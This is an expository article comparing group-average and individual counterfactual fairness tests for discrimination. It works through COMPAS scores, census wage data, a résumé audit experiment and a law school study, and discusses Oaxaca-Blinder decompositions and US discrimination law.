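# Single-Number and Pointwise Counterfactual Fairness Criteria in Litigation and Internal Audit

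## Two ways of testing a decision for discrimination

Counterfactual fairness tests check for discrimination in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or bail. The analyst estimates what the decision would have been if the people had belonged to a different group, such as another race, sex or age group, and compares the estimate with the actual decision. One version of the test averages the results over a whole group, and another tests each person separately. Both can use the same records, but a result that settles a claim about a group may be of little help to any one member of it.

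One example is COMPAS, a program from Northpointe (now Equivant) that American courts use to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges consult such scores when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences, and parole boards consult them too (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores together with each defendant's race, sex, age, criminal history and charge, and researchers have been reanalysing the data since.

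Norman Matloff's *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) derives a group statement from that file. White defendants have a mean score of 3.67, where lower scores are better for the defendant. Had they been Black, with the same recorded characteristics, their mean would have been 4.19.

An individual statement concerns one person. *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes a 27-year-old White defendant, whom it calls Bob, who had 13 priors and 24 charges and received a score of 5. Suppose a model that correctly gives 5 for Bob's record gives 6 (an invented figure) for a Black man with the same record. Then Bob, who scored 5, would have scored 6 had he been Black. Bob's lawyer could not have worked this out from the group statement, because a mean difference of 0.52 points is compatible with a difference of one point for Bob, or three, or none.

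The same paper compares Bob with Joe, a Black man of 55 with one prior and two charges, who received a score of 8. This comparison is not a counterfactual, because the two men differ in age and record as well as race, and two cases are far too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### Statistical terms

The outcome, or decision, is what the analyst is testing, such as a risk score, a salary or a rejection. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Covariates, written X, are a person's other recorded characteristics, such as education or prior convictions. A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that an analyst fits to past cases and uses to estimate the outcome from a person's covariates.

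COMPAS is a model that predicts reoffending. Matloff's analysis uses a second model to predict the COMPAS score from age, sex, priors and juvenile record. He fits this second model to the Black defendants alone, applies it to the White defendants' records and averages the predictions to get the 4.19.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some fact been different. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of fairness measures, explains that each person has a single factual outcome. Counterfactual outcomes are never observed, so analysts have to estimate them.

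An average effect is the mean difference that a factor makes to the outcome across a set of people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate from the COMPAS data that the average Black individual receives a risk score 12% to 19% higher than the rest of the population, other characteristics being equal. The range comes from using three methods to equalise those characteristics. In the first, the analyst weights people differently. If Black defendants are younger on average, for example, young Black defendants get less weight and young non-Black defendants get more, until the groups match on age. In the second, the analyst discards people who have no close match in the other group. In the third, the analyst uses a causal forest to sort defendants into many small categories of similar people, and compares Black with non-Black defendants within each. All three methods find higher scores for Black defendants,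 which is reassuring, but they adjust only for recorded characteristics, so an unrecorded one could still account for part of the difference.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Matloff found that women in the COMPAS data scored on average 0.46 points higher than they would have as men with the same characteristics, with a standard error of 0.05. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.36 to 0.56, which makes chance a poor explanation for the difference. Predictions for one person are usually much less precise, because individual errors cancel out only when averaged over many people.

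The 4.19 for White defendants is a group counterfactual mean, which is the average outcome that members of one group would have if their covariates were treated the way another group's are. Subtracting it from their actual mean gives the group gap, here 3.67 − 4.19 = −0.52. Matloff's criterion, Walk a Mile (WaM), reports the group gap for each ordered pair of groups, with separate entries for White defendants scored as Black and Black defendants scored as White.

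The corresponding quantity for one person is the individual gap, the difference between the actual and the counterfactual prediction. The analyst compares two predictions, rather than a prediction and the person's real score, because models seldom reproduce a score exactly. Suppose the model predicts a 7 for a White man with Bob's record, but Bob got a 5. The analyst should compare the prediction for a Black man with the 7, because using the 5 would count every peculiarity of Bob's case as an effect of race. The group gap is the mean of the individual gaps if the analyst uses the same pair of models and the same kind of counterfactual throughout.

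Pointwise counterfactual fairness requires that each individual would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. The standard source, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), stresses that its definition applies at the level of the individual and differs from a comparison between separate people with matching covariates. Matloff holds the covariates fixed, whereas in *Counterfactual Fairness* a change of race also changes whatever race causes, such as the neighbourhood a person lives in where housing has been segregated.

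People who disagree about the test can therefore disagree about the verdict. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, analysed the COMPAS file and found Black defendants about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5. They also concluded that COMPAS meets the definition by Kusner and colleagues with respect to race, because the causal diagram they inferred, partly from the data and partly from background assumptions, contains no path from race to the score. In the diagram, race and score are connected only through unobserved common causes (they suggest postcode as one). They derived the zero effect of race from this diagram rather than measuring it on any defendant. The 25-point gap is a raw difference that is not adjusted for criminal record. Rho and colleagues think it should still count as unfair.

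### Legal terms

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group without justification, as when an employer requires a strength test that the job does not call for and that far fewer women than men can pass.

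Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The law firm Ogletree describes how a disparate-impact claim proceeds under it. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

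On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argued that they exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pushed employers towards racial discrimination of their own. The guidelines belong to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. As Ogletree points out, such an opinion does not repeal a statute. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), though federal enforcement priorities may change.

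An employer who deliberately pays all women less is practising disparate treatment against a whole group, and differences in average pay are natural evidence of it. The group test therefore can't simply be matched with disparate impact and the individual test with disparate treatment.

A more useful distinction for choosing a test is who is complaining. In a class or systemic claim, many people allege that the same policy or pattern of decisions harmed them, and the court looks at the pattern. In an individual claim, one person alleges discrimination in the decision about them. Such a person's lawyers often look for a comparator, a real person outside the protected group who is similar in relevant respects and whose treatment they can set against the claimant's. (Joe would have trouble using Bob: their ages and records are too far apart.)

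Automated hiring has produced both situations. In Mobley v. Workday, a case about software that screens job applicants, a court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of people alleging age discrimination. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, contrasts a finding about a population with the position of a single candidate who contests a rejection. That candidate needs to know whether a protected characteristic changed this decision, and through which factors, which an average over all applicants does not show.

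Statistical evidence usually reaches a court through an expert witness, someone whose specialised knowledge allows them to give opinions as well as report facts. In a discrimination case, the expert might be a statistician who analyses the employer's records, writes a report and answers questions from the other side. The judge can exclude the analysis if it does not meet the rules on expert evidence. If the judge admits it, the expert still has to explain it to jurors, most of whom have never studied statistics.

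### Where the contrast comes from

Matloff has done this job in several discrimination cases, including Reid v. Google in California, and that experience shapes the seven properties he wants in a fairness criterion. People outside technical fields should be able to relate to it, and an expert should be able to describe it in plain language. It should make little explicit use of conditional quantities and consist of a single number for each pair of groups, with standard errors. It should also extend easily to people who belong to several protected groups, such as Black women, and properly account for covariates related to both the outcome and group membership.

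A conditional quantity is a figure calculated for a subset of cases. For instance, the false positive rate of a risk score is, among people who did not reoffend, the share labelled high-risk. People easily confuse it with the share of those labelled high-risk who did not reoffend, which can be a very different number.

Matloff's census data on programmers and engineers illustrates the requirement about covariates most clearly. Men are only two thirds as likely as women to be in the worst-paid of six occupations, and nearly three times as likely to be in the best-paid. Simply comparing men's and women's wages would mix the effect of occupation with any difference in pay for the same work. Removing sex from a prediction model would not solve this problem either, because occupation partly reveals a person's sex.

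Matloff says that no single criterion is best for every application, and he distinguishes litigation from analysis inside an organisation. He observes that many methods examine individual scenarios, such as a single woman of 36 applying for credit with a given bank balance and income. Inside a company, he says, this detail may be "informative, indeed necessary". In litigation he thinks it best to keep to one summary number, and he names the definition by Kusner and colleagues as an example of the pointwise approach that WaM avoids. He also thinks that a credit-scoring measure built from false positive and false negative rates may serve well in an internal document, but that most jurors would struggle with it.

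He reports no experiment with jurors. His case rests on his time as an expert witness and on research into how people misread statistics, which is decent evidence that complicated measures confuse people but weaker evidence that WaM doesn't. He also wants one number per comparison because an analyst who compares several policies or prediction methods across several protected groups would otherwise soon have more results than anyone can take in. Even with one number per comparison, four racial groups produce twelve figures, one for each ordered pair.

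Matloff also warns against oversimplifying, citing the maxim, credited to Einstein, that things should be as simple as possible but not simpler. He grants that some settings are fundamentally complex. In *dsld*, a later paper he co-wrote, Mittal, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) present software for analysing discrimination and point out that there may be no single difference in mean wages between men and women, because the difference may vary with age or other covariates. In their data on law graduates, White graduates with middling scores on the law school admission test passed the bar exam more often than others with the same scores, while at high scores the groups passed at about the same rate. Mittal and colleagues intend the software for both litigation and internal personnel analysis, so the distinction between the two uses looks less firm here than it did in 2022.

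Drawing the line by audience raises another problem. A suit by one rejected applicant is litigation, possibly with a jury, but it concerns a single decision. Companies, for their part, sometimes have to produce group figures even if they don't find them informative. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and Barach notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, which compare one group's selection rate with another's. An employer that gets a bad result then has to find out which decisions produced it, possibly among tens of thousands, and its reviewers can't tell from the ratios where to start.

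## One number for each pair of groups

Matloff's criterion starts with a separate prediction model for each group. Let X_i stand for the covariates of a person picked at random from group i, and let μ_j(t) be the average outcome among members of group j whose covariates are t. If group j is women and t is "aged 40, master's degree, 50 weeks worked", μ_j(t) is the average wage of women who fit that description. The group counterfactual mean is

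ν_ij = E[μ_j(X_i)]

where E takes the average over everyone in group i. The first subscript gives the group whose covariates go in, and the second gives the group whose treatment applies to them. When the two are the same, ν_ii is simply the group's actual mean outcome.

### The calculation

To estimate what men would earn if employers paid them as they pay women, an analyst fits a wage model to the women's records alone, applies it to each man's covariates and averages the predictions. In symbols, with hats for estimates and X_ik for the covariates of the kth of the n_i people in group i:

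ν̂_ij = (1/n_i) × Σ_k μ̂_j(X_ik)

Matloff's paper omits the division by n_i from this formula, so the printed formula gives a total rather than an average. The slip is harmless, since his version for linear models includes the division and his results are plainly averages.

His census data cover programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley in 2000, with their age, education, occupation and weeks worked. The men earned $63,554 on average. A linear model fitted to the women predicts a mean of $53,830 for the men's covariates, so the men's group gap is $9,724. The women earned $50,403 on average and would have earned $58,647 as men, so their group gap is −$8,243.

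The two gaps differ in size by $1,481. Because the models are linear, the men's gap is the difference between the two models' predicted wages at the men's average covariates. The women's gap is the same difference at the women's average covariates, with the sign reversed. If being a woman cost the same amount at every age and in every occupation, the gaps would be equal in size. The men's gap is larger, so the estimated cost must on balance be higher for the characteristics that are more common among men. Matloff doesn't report which characteristics these are.

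So even two groups produce two numbers. With s groups the table has s² entries, of which s are actual means, and the remaining s(s − 1) are counterfactual. The full COMPAS table, again from linear models, looks like this:

| Defendants | Scored as Black | Scored as White | Scored as Hispanic | Scored as Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.28 (actual) | 4.78 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| White | 4.19 | 3.67 (actual) | 3.20 | 2.94 |
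| Hispanic | 4.36 | 3.77 | 3.32 (actual) | 3.07 |
| Other | 4.36 | 3.76 | 3.31 | 3.05 (actual) |

For every group of defendants in the table, the model for Black defendants gives the highest mean score, followed by the models for White, Hispanic and other defendants. Black defendants score 1.61 points higher than White defendants on average. Scoring Black defendants with the White model lowers their mean by only 0.50 points, to 4.78. The other 1.11 points of the difference are associated with differences in age, sex and criminal record.

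Matloff repeated the analysis with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and do not assume straight-line relationships. No entry changed by more than 0.13 points, so the pattern doesn't depend on using a linear model.

Twelve counterfactual figures are manageable, but the count grows quickly with each added group. Matloff merged the Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" because there were too few of them. Keeping them separate would have meant 30 figures, and splitting the four groups in the table by sex would mean 56.

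He also extends the method to error rates, such as the false positive rate White loan applicants would have if they were Black with the same qualifications. His formula is wrong because it divides by the share of people the model predicts to be positive, when it should divide by the share who are actually negative. It therefore measures the fraction of positive predictions that are mistaken. He uses the extension on Dutch census data to predict who has a prestigious occupation, and reports a false positive rate of 19% for men that would rise to 22% if they were women. If his software follows the printed formula, those figures are not false positive rates.

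### Standard errors

For linear models, Matloff derives the sampling variance of a group counterfactual mean, and the standard error is its square root:

Var(ν̂_ij) ≈ A_i′ Cov(β̂_j) A_i + (1/n_i) β̂_j′ Cov(X_i) β̂_j

Here A_i is the list of average covariates in group i, β̂_j is the list of coefficients in the model for group j, Cov is a table of variances and covariances, and the prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row. The first term reflects uncertainty about how group j's covariates relate to its outcomes. It is large when group j is small, whatever the size of group i. The second term arises because the members of group i are themselves a sample.

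Matloff's derivation is flawed because he drops the intercept, the constant in each model, on the grounds that he has centred the data by subtracting the means. Suppose that men and women have identical covariates and an employer pays every woman $5,000 less. After centring, both groups have average covariates of zero, so a model without an intercept predicts the same average wage for both and misses the $5,000 difference. Adding a covariate that equals 1 for everyone restores the intercept and fixes this.

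None of his published results depend on the formula, because his software uses only the bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a random sample from the data with replacement, refits the models and recalculates the result. The standard deviation of these results is the standard error. The bootstrap suits random forests, for which he has no formula. It can also recalculate the gap for each sample, which is useful because an analyst can't get the variance of the gap by adding the variances of the actual and counterfactual means when both means are calculated from the same people.

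Using 100 resamples of the COMPAS data, Matloff found that men scored 0.56 points lower than they would have as women, with a standard error of 0.08. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.40 to 0.72, so the sex difference is clear in both directions. Whether it amounts to unfairness towards women is a separate dispute. He gives no standard errors for the race table. The sex results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The actual mean scores are 4.05 for women and 4.50 for men in his first table, but 4.11 and 4.60 in the bootstrap table. Resampling should hardly change a plain average in a file of several thousand defendants.

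### A check against a randomised experiment

One of Matloff's examples can be worked out without a model. Its data come from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned distinctively White names to half the résumés and distinctively Black names to the other half. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names.

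Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés should have the same covariates on average, and they nearly do. In each set, 72% of applicants have a college degree, 48% list an e-mail address and 45% have employment gaps. Average experience is 7.86 years for White names and 7.83 for Black names. The largest difference among the listed résumé items is in computer skills, which appear on 81% of résumés with White names and 83% of those with Black names.

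If the covariates of groups i and j have the same distribution, it makes no difference whose covariates go into group j's model:

ν_ij = E[μ_j(X_i)] = E[μ_j(X_j)] = ν_jj

White-named applicants treated as Black should therefore get callbacks at about the actual Black rate, and Black-named applicants treated as White at about the actual White rate. Matloff's random forests give something else:

| Comparison | First analysis | Bootstrap analysis | Rate implied by the experiment |
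|---|---|---|---|
| White names treated as Black | 3% | 4% | 6.45% |
| Black names treated as White | 5% | 6% | 9.65% |

All four estimates are too low, by between 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The standard errors of the two actual callback rates are about half a percentage point, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The imbalance in computer skills is not a plausible explanation either. Even if listing these skills changed the chance of a callback by ten percentage points, a two-point difference in the share of applicants who list them would shift the average by only 0.2 points.

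The error affects the conclusions. Matloff reports that applicants with White names would have had only about 40% of their actual chance of a callback with Black names, and that applicants with Black names did not seem to benefit from White ones. The experiment implies a gap of 3.2 percentage points in both directions. White-named applicants would have had about two thirds of their actual chance with Black names, and Black-named applicants' chance would have been about 50% higher with White names.

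The cause has to be inferred, but it is most likely how the forest handles a rare outcome. If each tree votes for "callback" or "no callback", and fewer than one résumé in ten gets a callback, too many trees will vote "no callback" on résumés the forest hasn't seen, and the average prediction will be too low. The actual rates on the diagonal of his table are observed averages and don't have this bias, so the comparison is between an accurate figure and a biased one. Within each analysis, the two counterfactual rates fall short by similar proportions, which is consistent with this explanation.

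An analyst could test the idea by training the forest on some of the Black-named résumés and predicting callbacks for the rest. If those predictions also averaged well below 6.45%, the forest would be at fault. The problem can't arise in the same way with an ordinary linear model, because its predictions for the group it was fitted to always average to that group's actual mean. For other models, comparing two predictions for unseen cases, rather than a prediction and an observed average, would remove some of the bias they share.

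Matloff also splits the résumés by both race and sex, and seems to have swapped two labels. His table gives actual callback rates of 10% for Black men and 6% for White women, but Bertrand and Mullainathan report 5.83% for Black men and 9.89% for White women. With the labels corrected, all four comparisons between races within the same sex are again too low, by roughly three to five points. (This check doesn't work for comparisons between the sexes, because the researchers sent male names almost exclusively to sales jobs.) His remark that Black men would benefit from being White men is based on the row that really describes White women.

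This damages the résumé results much more than the others. The census and COMPAS outcomes are not rare yes-or-no events, and the linear models and forests largely agree on them. The bootstrap standard error also does not capture the bias. It is about one point for the résumé gaps, although both gaps are off by about three, because it measures only variation across resamples and the forest predicts too low in every one.

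### Older versions of the same method

Statisticians were comparing groups this way long before anyone applied it to machine learning. The Peters-Belson method, named after papers by Peters (1941) and Belson (1956), fits a regression to one group and uses it to predict outcomes for the other. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way to split a difference in average wages into two parts, usually called "explained" and "unexplained". The explained part comes from differences in covariates, and the unexplained part comes from differences in how the covariates translate into wages.

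The census figures show the connection. The raw difference between men's and women's mean wages is $13,151. An Oaxaca-Blinder analysis can split it in two ways:

- 13,151 = 9,724 unexplained + 3,426 explained, if the analyst uses the men's covariates for the unexplained part
- 13,151 = 8,243 unexplained + 4,907 explained, if the analyst uses the women's

(Because of rounding, both lines add up to a dollar too little.) The unexplained parts are the two Walk a Mile gaps, except that the second has the opposite sign. This is true in general, with or without linear models. Słoczyński's *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (2020) defines the same two averages as the "average gain for advantaged individuals" and the "average loss for disadvantaged individuals". It lists earlier studies that estimated such gaps with matching, reweighting and regression trees.

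Matloff's contribution is better described as bringing an established method into the debate on algorithmic fairness than as a new criterion, though he presents it as new and cites none of Peters, Belson, Oaxaca and Blinder. He adds a memorable name, a table that covers any number of groups, and a way of stating the result that non-specialists can follow. His criterion also has standard errors, which most of the fairness criteria he compared it with lacked, but Jann's *The Blinder–Oaxaca Decomposition for Linear Regression Models* had covered how to estimate them for the older method in 2008.

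The method has been used for so long that its weaknesses are well known, which helps anyone who wants to rely on it. Much of its history concerns university pay. After Congress banned sex discrimination in education in 1972, the American Association of University Professors published studies that modelled salaries with multiple regression, which uses several covariates at once. Many universities copied them. Meanwhile, economists were using the technique in court as expert witnesses. According to *How Economists Entered the ‘Numbers Game’* (2020), a history of American employment cases between 1971 and 1989, judges in the late 1970s were highly sceptical of multiple regression but did not systematically reject it.

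The choice between group and individual results also came up in the pay studies. Ferree and McQuillan (1998), in *Gender-Based Pay Gaps*, contrast a "policy capturing" approach with a "flagging" approach, and trace their supporters' disagreement to two ideas of discrimination, one institutional and one individual. The choice affects who gets a raise. The professors' association recommends that a university fit a line to men's salaries and raise the salary of each woman below the line up to it. Women already above the line get no raise, even if they would have been paid more as men.

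*Study of Salary Differentials by Gender and Discipline* recommends instead that the university add to each woman's salary the difference between what the men's model and the women's model predict for someone with her record. A woman whose pay is above average for her record stays above average. The mean raise equals the size of the women's group gap, so multiplying that size by the number of women gives the cost of the remedy.

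### What a single regression coefficient does to the two gaps

Many analysts fit one regression to everyone instead of a separate model for each group. They include the usual covariates and an indicator for group membership, and report the coefficient on the indicator as the difference between the groups. This gives a single number for a pair of groups without specifying a direction, but it forces every other covariate to have the same effect in both groups.

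*Study of Salary Differentials by Gender and Discipline* shows this drawback with data from an unnamed university. With separate slopes, men's salaries rise by $1,188 for each year since their degree and women's by $917, so the difference widens by $271 a year. A pooled regression gives both sexes a rise of $1,065, so it can't show the widening. When the paper adds years at the current institution as a second covariate, the pooled coefficient for sex has a p-value of about 0.10, which most analysts would report as no significant difference. Allowing the effects of both covariates to differ by sex and testing all the sex terms together gives a p-value of 0.0001. Mittal and colleagues' software also fits separate models, but it reports the differences at covariate values that the user picks instead of averaging them.

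If the effects do differ between groups, the pooled coefficient is still an average of the two directional gaps, but a peculiar one. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, proved that the weight on each group's gap is inversely related to the size of that group. In the simplest case, where the covariates vary equally in both groups (in a sense that he makes precise), the result is approximately

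pooled coefficient ≈ (share of disadvantaged) × gain + (share of advantaged) × loss

where "gain" is the average gap for members of the advantaged group and "loss" is the average gap for members of the disadvantaged group, both counted as positive when the advantaged group does better. An average over the whole population would use the shares the other way round.

In a pooled regression, the larger group dominates the estimates of the covariates' effects. If nine employees in ten are White, the pooled slopes will be close to those for White employees. The regression then works much like a model fitted to White employees and applied to Black ones, so the race coefficient roughly measures how much less Black employees receive than they would if they were treated as White employees are.

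Słoczyński shows how this can affect a well-known result on the test scores of American children starting kindergarten. White children made up 81% of his sample. With controls for family background and other characteristics, the average gain for White children in mathematics was 0.181 on a standardised scale, and the average loss for Black children was 0.051. The approximation gives 0.19 × 0.181 + 0.81 × 0.051 = 0.076, which matches the pooled regression coefficient. That is about half the average difference across all the children, which is 0.157.

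The effect is often smaller. In American wage data for 2004, the pooled coefficient was 0.109 on the logarithm of hourly wages, compared with a loss of 0.107 for Black men and a gain of 0.139 for White men. But what the coefficient measures depends on the make-up of the sample. In a mostly Black workforce, the same regression would mainly measure the gain for White workers, even if no one's pay had changed.

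Walk a Mile avoids this by keeping the two directions apart, which is its clearest technical advantage over a pooled coefficient.

Someone still has to decide which direction matters. Słoczyński suggests that the disadvantaged group's loss is often the most intuitive choice, since it compares what Black workers earn with what they would earn under White workers' pay structure. Matloff leads with the opposite direction, estimating what men would earn as women. That figure happens to be the larger of the two in the census data.

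### How much the method assumes

WaM doesn't require a straight-line relationship or a bell-shaped distribution of wages, but it does require more assumptions than Matloff acknowledges. He writes that, as long as the averages exist, "there are really no statistical assumptions underlying WaM".

The groups have to overlap, because μ_j(t) is an average over members of group j with covariates t, and without such people there is nothing to average. Suppose a firm employs men in every grade but women only in the lower ones. The analyst can estimate what the women would earn as men, because every woman has male colleagues in her grade. But to estimate what men in the higher grades would earn as women, the analyst has to guess what the firm would pay women in grades where it employs none. A linear model will still produce a figure by extending the line fitted to women in the lower grades. The National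 Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) warns that where relationships are far from linear and the groups' covariates differ greatly, poor overlap may make reliable estimates impossible, and that simple models can conceal the problem.

The model also has to fit well, particularly for unusual people. Matloff acknowledges this with the example of predicting weight from height by averaging a person's nearest neighbours in the data. A very tall person's neighbours are mostly shorter, and therefore lighter, so the prediction is too low. Random forests have a similar weakness. These errors matter most when one group's typical members are unusual in the other group, which is also when an analyst most needs an adjustment, because a simple comparison of averages would mislead.

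In the census example, switching to the forest raises the estimate of women's mean wage as men from $58,647 to $59,464, which widens their gap from $8,243 to $9,061, or by about 10%. The men's gap grows by only about 1%. In a set of German credit records, women's rate of good credit ratings falls by eight points when a logistic model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) treats them as men, and by six when a forest does. None of these changes reverses a conclusion, but a 10% difference could affect the outcome of a damages claim.

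A less familiar objection is that the regression may run in the wrong direction. Walk a Mile compares the pay of people with equal qualifications, while reverse regression compares the qualifications of people with equal pay. The two can give different answers about the same workforce. *Wage discrimination*, which favours reverse regression, argues that the choice between them depends on assumptions about how employers set wages and what makes up the unexplained part of a wage. The argument applies equally to Matloff's criterion and to Oaxaca and Blinder's.

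So far, the question has been whether the estimate is accurate as a description. Saying that men *would* earn $53,830 if they were women is a stronger claim, and Słoczyński sets out three assumptions that would justify it. The first is overlap. The second is that the treatment of one group provides a realistic alternative for the other. This fails if changing one group's pay would change everyone's, as might happen if an employer with a fixed wage budget had to cut men's salaries to raise women's. The third is that, among people with the same recorded covariates, group membership is unrelated to any unrecorded characteristic that affects the outcome. If Black workers attended worse schools on average than White workers with the same years of education, and employers paid more for better schooling, the gap would include the effect of school quality.

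More data can't correct the error from a missing characteristic unless the data include that characteristic, and a standard error can't reveal the error. The National Research Council calls it misleading to label the unexplained part "the share due to discrimination", because that part also contains the effects of whatever the analyst left out. The council adds that it is equally misleading to treat the explained part as free of discrimination, since barriers elsewhere may have shaped the covariates. The choice of covariates is therefore itself disputed.

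Even if all three assumptions hold, the counterfactual is only an attribute flip, which changes the recorded group and holds all the covariates fixed. The $58,647 is an estimate of what the women in the census would have earned as men with the same occupations, education and weeks of work. It doesn't account for the possibility that some of them might have entered a better-paid occupation had they been men.

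## Counterfactual fairness for each individual

Kusner and colleagues need a theory of what group membership causes in order to count knock-on effects such as a change of occupation. They write the theory as a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each recorded variable from its causes and unrecorded background factors. A structural counterfactual changes a person's group and then uses the equations to update everything the group influences.

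### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the protected attribute, such as race. The person actually belongs to group a, and a′ is a group they might have belonged to instead.
- X stands for the covariates and x for this person's values.
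- U stands for background factors, such as talent, that help to shape the covariates but that no recorded variable causes.
- Ŷ is the prediction or decision under test. The hat distinguishes it from Y, the outcome it predicts, such as whether a borrower repays.
- Ŷ_a′(U) is the prediction for a person with background factors U after the analyst sets the group to a′ and updates everything that depends on it.
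- P(… | X = x, A = a) is a probability given the person's actual group and covariates.

The same facts appear after the bar on both sides, so the right-hand side describes what members of group a with record x would have received in group a′, not what real members of a′ with the same record receive. Suppose that belonging to group 1 adds one point to a test score, so that X = A + U. If two people score 10, U is 10 for the one in group 0 and 9 for the one in group 1. A predictor that reports U gives them different results but is still fair, because neither person's result would change if their group did.

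### The calculation for one person

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a classifier to estimate the probability that someone has committed fraud. Nationality, N, is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income, I, is on a scale from 0 to 1:

N = U_N

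I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I

In the second equation, being local adds 0.2 to a person's income, and U_I covers everything else that affects it. Take a local man with an income of 0.9, for whom the classifier gives a fraud probability of 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: the analyst works out the man's background factors from his record. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U_I, his U_I is 0.2.
2. Action: the analyst replaces the first equation with N = 0 and leaves the second alone.
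3. Prediction: the analyst recalculates his income with the same U_I, which gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, and runs the classifier on an immigrant with that income.

(The paper sets N to 1 in the second step, which must be a misprint, since the man is already local.) The classifier treats him fairly if it gives 0.2 again, and the classifier meets the criterion if the same holds for everyone.

Two invented classifiers illustrate the test. The first calculates the fraud probability as 1.1 − I, without using nationality. It gives the man 0.2 as a local and 0.4 as an immigrant, so it fails. The second uses 0.9 − I + 0.2N. It passes because it gives him 0.2 in both cases, although it uses nationality openly. It would fail an attribute-flip test, because changing his nationality while holding his income at 0.9 lowers the result from 0.2 to 0. When the income equation is substituted into the second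 formula, the nationality terms cancel and leave 0.4 − U_I, so his nationality doesn't affect the result.

In this example the record determines U_I exactly, but often many combinations of background factors could have produced the same record. Abduction then assigns each combination a probability, and the analyst compares two distributions of predictions, which is why the definition contains probabilities.

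### What a fair predictor can use

The three steps also show why the simplest way to build a fair predictor is to use only information that group membership does not affect. Abduction infers the background factors, action changes the group, and prediction recalculates only what group membership affects. Everything else keeps its value, so a predictor that uses nothing but this unchanged information must give the same answer in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

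This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The second tax classifier uses income, which nationality affects, but passes because the effect cancels. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges by colour will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race avoids this, because the race term subtracts the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving. If race also affected the recorded accident rate in some other way, the same regression would be unfair.

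How much information an analyst can extract depends on how much they are willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- At level 1, the predictor uses only recorded covariates that group membership does not cause. The analyst has to know which covariates these are but needs no equations. In many problems there are few or none.
- At level 2, the analyst postulates an unrecorded factor, such as a student's knowledge, that influences the covariates with some randomness. The predictor uses an estimate of this factor.
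- At level 3, the analyst writes equations that determine each covariate completely, usually as an effect of group membership plus an error term. The predictor uses the error terms.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex influenced both the earlier grades and the exam scores, so they could use none of these variables at level 1.

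The level 2 model assumes that a student's knowledge, race and sex all affect earlier grades, exam score and first-year grades, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. The level 3 model uses the differences between each student's actual earlier grades and exam score and the values predicted from race and sex alone. For example, if a student has a grade average of 3.4 and the prediction from race and sex is 3.1, the model uses 0.3.

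They fitted the models to 80% of the students and measured the errors on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Predictor | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
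| Fair, level 3 | Error terms for earlier grades and exam score | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are modestly larger than the full model's, by 6% and 5%, though the data are noisy and no model predicts the grades very well. The fair model with stronger assumptions has the smaller error, which fits the idea that such assumptions help a model extract more information, but the gap between the two fair models is only 0.011 and the table gives no standard errors.

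They tested the two ordinary models for fairness by assuming the level 2 model was true and simulating students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predicted grades and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted equations sex hardly affects earlier grades or exam scores.

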